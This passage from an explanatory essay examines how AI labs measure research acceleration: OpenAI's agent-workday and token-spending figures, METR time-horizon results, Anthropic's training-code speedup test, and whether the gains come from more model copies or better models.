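OpenAI warns against reading too much into these counts. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than code or experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

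Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do. The Rundown AI explains that OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and divides by eight, which gives 3.1 agent workdays for each human one. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress therefore counts the same as one that makes a discovery. The figure still gives a rough count of copies. Three eight-hour days fill 24 hours, so about one agent was running around the clock for each researcher. The total is far below the millions of copies that OpenAI's chips could run, according to earlier estimates.

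Use also differs greatly among OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that spending has recently doubled about every month, a rate at which a 124-fold increase takes seven months. Growth this fast can't last long, but it shows that the researchers still find additional tokens worth having, though they may be less careful about cost than if they were paying themselves.

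### More copies or better ones?

Models also became much better over the same period. On METR's original chart, the time horizon, its measure of how long a task models can complete, doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test with tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A longer horizon means that a model can finish harder jobs, and it doesn't depend on how many copies a company runs.

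Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company that ran a thousand more copies on test design would mostly get more useless tests, which its staff would have to read.

In one of its internal tests, Anthropic has every new model try to make some training code run faster. Because the task stays the same, the test isolates the effect of better models fairly well. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI is best at tasks like this, with a clear score and quick feedback, so research as a whole can't have improved nearly as much.

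The timing of Anthropic's code figures also points to better models as a cause of the gains. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff had Mythos Preview, and 8 times in the second. But a better model also gives people a reason to start more sessions. Staff who had one agent open in November may have had six in March, for example, and the code figures would show only the combined effect of better models and more sessions.

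The other measurements don't isolate the effect of running more copies either. Anthropic's index measures the quality of finished models, regardless of how they were produced. Cotra's tenfold gain combines any increases in the number, speed and quality of the copies. OpenAI's token counts rise when there are more copies, but also when each copy writes faster or reasons for longer before answering.

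Very different combinations of more, faster and better workers could produce the same total. With λ at 0.6, a company could get ten times the research labour from 46 times as many equally good workers, or from five times as many if each worked twice as fast and did work worth 1.9 times as much. In the first case, anyone with last year's weights and enough chips could repeat what Anthropic has done, but in the second they would also need this year's model.
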